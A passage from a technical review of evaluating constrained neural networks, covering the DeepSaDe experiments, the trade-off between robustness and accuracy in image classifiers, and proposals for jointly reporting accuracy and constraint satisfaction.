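For songs, the most accurate network also had the most counterexamples. Checking the constraints only at the data points did not distinguish the two networks trained with penalties, but one had counterexamples near 29% of the songs and the other near 42%. Higher accuracy does not always mean more violations, since the network trained with the ordinary penalty was less accurate than DeepSaDe and had more counterexamples. The accuracy figures vary by 4 to 8 percentage points between runs, and Goyal and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between DeepSaDe and the penalties on songs or loans.

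The song result needs some caution because a song can have a counterexample only if its neighbourhood contains an input that counts as a Beatles song. So either at least 42% of the songs are by the Beatles, or the search could change a song's artist to the Beatles by moving the artist's code by up to 0.1. In the second case, many of the counterexamples would have a different artist from the original song and would hardly count as near it.

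For expenses, the guarantee raised the error by about a quarter and the training time from four minutes to 28 hours. The penalty's AdI of 0.97 may be higher than a penalty has to produce, because the researchers chose the penalty weight by counting violations at the data points. Choosing the weight by checking neighbourhoods might have given a lower AdI, perhaps with a larger error.

### Compliant networks that are no better than guessing

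Goyal and colleagues also tried two tasks whose rules Marabou can't handle, so they report satisfaction only at the data points. In one, the network takes a person's ranking of six kinds of sushi and predicts their ranking of four others. It has 16 yes-or-no outputs, one for each combination of a kind and a position. The rule is that the outputs must form a valid ranking, with one kind in each position and one position for each kind.

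The last two rows of the table, which are not from the experiment, give the scores that two models without any knowledge of sushi would get if all 24 orders were equally common.

| Model | Proper order (%) | Whole order correct (%) | Single outputs correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.04 | 0.01 | 75.69 |
| Semantic loss | 100 | 4.06 | 63.16 |
| DeepSaDe | 100 | 11.08 | 67.17 |
| Always the same order | 100 | 4.17 | 62.5 |
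| Always "no" | 0 | 0 | 75 |

The network trained with semantic loss always satisfied the rule but was no more accurate than a model that gives everyone the same order. Goyal and colleagues explain that the penalty needed such a large weight that the labels hardly mattered. The ordinary network almost never produced an order at all, so it rarely satisfied the rule or predicted the correct order. It still had the highest share of correct individual outputs, because predicting "no" for every output already gets 75% of them right.

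An order that breaks the rule can't be correct, so obeying the rule is necessary for accuracy here. DeepSaDe therefore improved the share of correct orders, but it still got about eight out of nine wrong.

### Labels that break the rule

A perfectly accurate model breaks a rule wherever the labels do. In the *DeepSaDe* data, 35,317 of the 41,417 households broke at least one of the expense rules, so a model that reproduced every label would satisfy all the rules at only 14.7% of the data points. The labels also break the rule for 41 of the 793 songs and 40 of the 492 loans, so a model that obeys the rule can match at most 94.8% of the song labels and 91.9% of the loan decisions.

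In both *SaDe* and *DeepSaDe*, Goyal and colleagues measured accuracy only on test records whose labels obey the rules. They argue that a model should not reproduce a forbidden label, and that nobody knows what it should predict instead. The second claim is true of a household that overspends, because one could reduce its expenses in many ways, but not of the loan rule, which permits only the answer "refuse".

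The published error for expenses excludes the 85% of households whose records break a rule. Of two models with the same error, one could predict zero spending for all these households, while the other could predict the permitted amounts closest to what they actually spent. An evaluator could report the distance to the closest permitted prediction as a separate figure.

The choice also favours models that predict low expenses. Suppose two households each earn 3,000 dollars, and the first spends 2,500 while the second spends 4,000. A model that predicts 2,500 for both has no error on the first household, and its error of 1,500 on the second doesn't count because that household breaks the rule. The most accurate model that obeys the rule would predict 3,000 for the second household, but it would score no better.

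The error figures are also unreliable when few labels obey the rules. In the smaller expense data in *SaDe*, only 138 households have such labels, or about 28 in each test fold. The solver's models had a mean squared error of 192 on these households, compared with 243 for the penalty, but each figure varied by more than 100 between runs. Satisfaction and AdI also cover the households whose labels break the rules, which the error leaves out.

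### Whether accuracy has to suffer

A constraint can reduce accuracy because it conflicts with the data, or because the training method fails to find a model that does well on both accuracy and the constraint. Only the first kind of loss is unavoidable. The 40 forbidden loan decisions are a conflict between the constraint and the data, and an evaluator can measure its size by counting labels.

In *DeepSaDe*'s remaining task, the loss of accuracy comes from the training method. The network sees four pictures of handwritten digits and names the digits that appear. The digits it names must add up to more than 10. Every label satisfies this rule, so a perfect model would too. An ordinary network satisfied it for 88.00% of the data points and named the whole set of digits correctly for 23.94%. DeepSaDe always satisfied the rule but named the whole set correctly for only 6.62%, and it took 63 hours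 to train instead of 54 minutes. One possible reason for the lower accuracy is that the interval bounds are loose, so the method also rejects networks that satisfy the rule.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) that the data can make robustness and accuracy conflict in classification, even when no label is forbidden. They constructed data with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. One strong feature equals y with probability 0.95 and −y otherwise. Each of d weak features follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1.

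Let d be 10,000 and η be 0.03. A single weak feature has the right sign only 51% of the time, but the average of all 10,000 has it 99.87% of the time. An attacker who can change every feature by 2η, or 0.06, can make the weak features look exactly like those of the other class. A classifier that relies on their average is then right only 0.13% of the time. One that uses the strong feature alone is right 95% of the time, with or without the attack.

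No classifier can do well on both counts. Tsipras and colleagues prove that if its ordinary error is at most δ, its accuracy under this attack is at most

0.95/0.05 · δ = 19δ

When an attacked input looks the same as an ordinary one, with matching weak features, the two belong to opposite classes, so a classifier that is right about one is wrong about the other. Inputs whose strong and weak features disagree make up 95% of attacked inputs but only 5% of ordinary ones, so they are 19 times as common under attack. Inputs whose features agree are rarer under attack. The rate of correct answers under attack can therefore be at most 19 times the error rate on ordinary inputs. A classifier with 99% accuracy on ordinary inputs can have at most 19% accuracy under attack, even with unlimited training data.

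In their 2020 reply, Yang and colleagues accept the theorem but deny that it describes real images. Its constructed classes overlap, because normal distributions are unbounded and the strong feature is sometimes wrong. The theorem also requires an attack at least as large as the distance between the two class averages in each weak feature. In the image sets Yang and colleagues measured, the classes are much further apart than the usual attack radii.

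They blame the training methods instead. Their adversarially trained network for CIFAR-10 photographs classified 99.84% of the training images correctly, and 93.45% under attack, but this performance only partly carried over to test images, where the figures were 83.51% and 43.51%. For photographs of house numbers, they then added dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training and often helps it generalise. With one robust training method, accuracy rose from 91.85% to 94.10% and accuracy under attack from 54.37% to 62.41%. Since both rose, the network without dropout had not reached the limit of what the data allow.

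Researchers have since found more ways to recover some of the lost accuracy. Adversarial training normally alters all training images by up to 8/255. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) reduced this limit to 0.8/255 for images that a network classifies correctly when unaltered but misclassifies after a change of only that size. Accuracy on unaltered images improved, and robustness hardly changed.

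However, the gap has not closed. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust image classifiers published between 2018 and 2024 with ordinary ones. The table compares networks of the same or a similar design.

| Images and radius | Robust models | Average difference in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, largest change 8/255 | 98 | −7.59 |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean distance 0.5 | 20 | −3.50 |
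| CIFAR-100, largest change 8/255 | 38 | −17.47 |
| ImageNet, largest change 4/255 | 30 | −8.52 |

Only two of the robust models were more accurate than their ordinary counterparts, by 0.40 and 0.39 points. The comparison is rough, because the ordinary accuracies come from other publications with different training procedures, and about half the models had no exact counterpart. It also doesn't establish whether the gap is inevitable, since it covers only models that people have managed to train so far. Still, anyone choosing a robust image classifier can expect to lose some accuracy. In October 2026, *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* still described the trade-off as hard to handle.

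Satisfying domain constraints can reduce accuracy much less. For a given household, both expense rules are linear limits on the predictions, and an engineer can build such limits into the network. *CAffNet* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) does this with an extra layer trained together with the rest of the network, and guarantees the constraints for every input. It proves that the resulting networks can still approximate a wide range of functions, as ordinary networks can, and *HardNet* (2024) proves the same for a related design. *Enforcing Hard Linear Constraints in Deep Learning Models with Decision Rules* (2025) reports competitive accuracy for a third design. These results show that the network's form need not be an obstacle to accuracy, but a network that obeys a rule still can't reproduce labels that break it.

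Correcting a model's predictions after training is sometimes enough. In *SaDe*, Goyal and colleagues trained linear classifiers without the constraints and replaced each forbidden prediction with the highest-scoring permitted one. This gave an AdI of 0 and an accuracy of 82.97% on songs and 78.54% on loans, slightly higher than with any other method they tried. They considered the approach unsuitable for expenses, because scaling all the predictions down to fit the income might still leave the predicted spending on going out too high.

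For these two rules, though, a second step solves the problem. The earlier household has an income of 3,000 dollars and predicted expenses of 3,200, including 180 for going out. Scaling brings the total to 3,000 and the amount for going out to about 169. Reducing the amount for going out to its limit of 150 lowers the total further, so both rules hold. The corrected predictions may be less accurate than those of a network trained with the rules built in, but the correction takes almost no time.

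### Reporting both figures

Readers can't tell from accuracy and CSat alone what share of data points meet both criteria, with a correct prediction and a satisfied constraint. With accuracy a and CSat c, this share can be anywhere from a + c − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) to the smaller of a and c. If both are 80%, it is between 60% and 80%.

Some researchers multiply the figures instead. In *A General Framework*, Flinkow and colleagues chose the best result for their digit classifier by the product of accuracy, CAcc and CSec, so as not to favour any of the three. The product made sense there, since it ranked the DL2 network far above the ordinary one, which was slightly more accurate but failed the search for violations at nearly every data point. In other cases, a product can rank models in the wrong order:

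| Model | Accuracy | CSat | Product | Correct and free of violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | 80% | 64% | 80% |
| Second | 85% | 85% | 72% | 70% |

The first model's errors and violations fall on the same 20% of the data points. The second model gets 15% of the points wrong and has violations near a different 15%. The second model has the higher product of accuracy and the share of points without a nearby violation, although fewer of its points are free of both problems. The product equals the share of points free of both problems only if errors and violations occur independently.

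For classification robustness, multiplying accuracy by CSat counts errors twice, because CSat already excludes every misclassified data point. Suppose one model has an accuracy of 90% and a CSat of 60%, and another has 99% and 56%. The products are 54.0% and 55.4%, so the second model ranks higher, even though the first classifies more data points correctly throughout their neighbourhoods. For this constraint, the share of data points that are classified correctly and also satisfy the constraint is CSat itself. Yang and colleagues define this quantity for a whole distribution of data and call it astuteness.

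Products also don't suit regression, because error has no fixed upper limit and lower values are better. For the gliding drone's controller, Flinkow and colleagues list the error next to the constraint figures. Training with DL2 penalties raised the error to between 1.8 and 5.1 times the ordinary controller's, depending on the rule. Whether that increase is acceptable depends on how precisely the drone has to fly.

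Accuracy on disturbed inputs also combines accuracy and robustness, but it can fall as accuracy on the original inputs rises. With two classes, a disturbance that flips a wrong prediction makes it right. Suppose disturbances flip 60% of the right predictions and 60% of the wrong ones. A model with an accuracy of 80% then gets 0.8 · 0.4 + 0.2 · 0.6 = 44% of the disturbed inputs right, while one with an accuracy of 90% gets only 42%. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) points out that this happens whenever disturbances flip more than half of a model's predictions. The joint share avoids the problem because it counts a data point only if the model also classifies it correctly without the disturbance.

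The joint share doesn't show why the other data points failed. Bunzel keeps accuracy and robustness separate for a similar reason, and recommends stating how accurate an ordinary model is on the same task. Without that figure, readers can't tell whether an accuracy of 84% is two percentage points below the ordinary model's or ten.

An evaluator can keep all this information by counting the four possible cases:

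| Model | Correct, no violation | Correct, violation | Wrong, no violation | Wrong, violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Second | 70% | 15% | 15% | 0% |

The first two columns add up to accuracy, and the first and third add up to CSat. If the verifier leaves some neighbourhoods undecided, the table needs two more columns for them, one for correct predictions and one for wrong ones.

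Data points whose labels break the rule need a separate count, because a model can't both match such a label and obey the rule. In *DeepSaDe*'s expense data, at most 14.7% of households could appear in the first column, even for a model with no avoidable errors.
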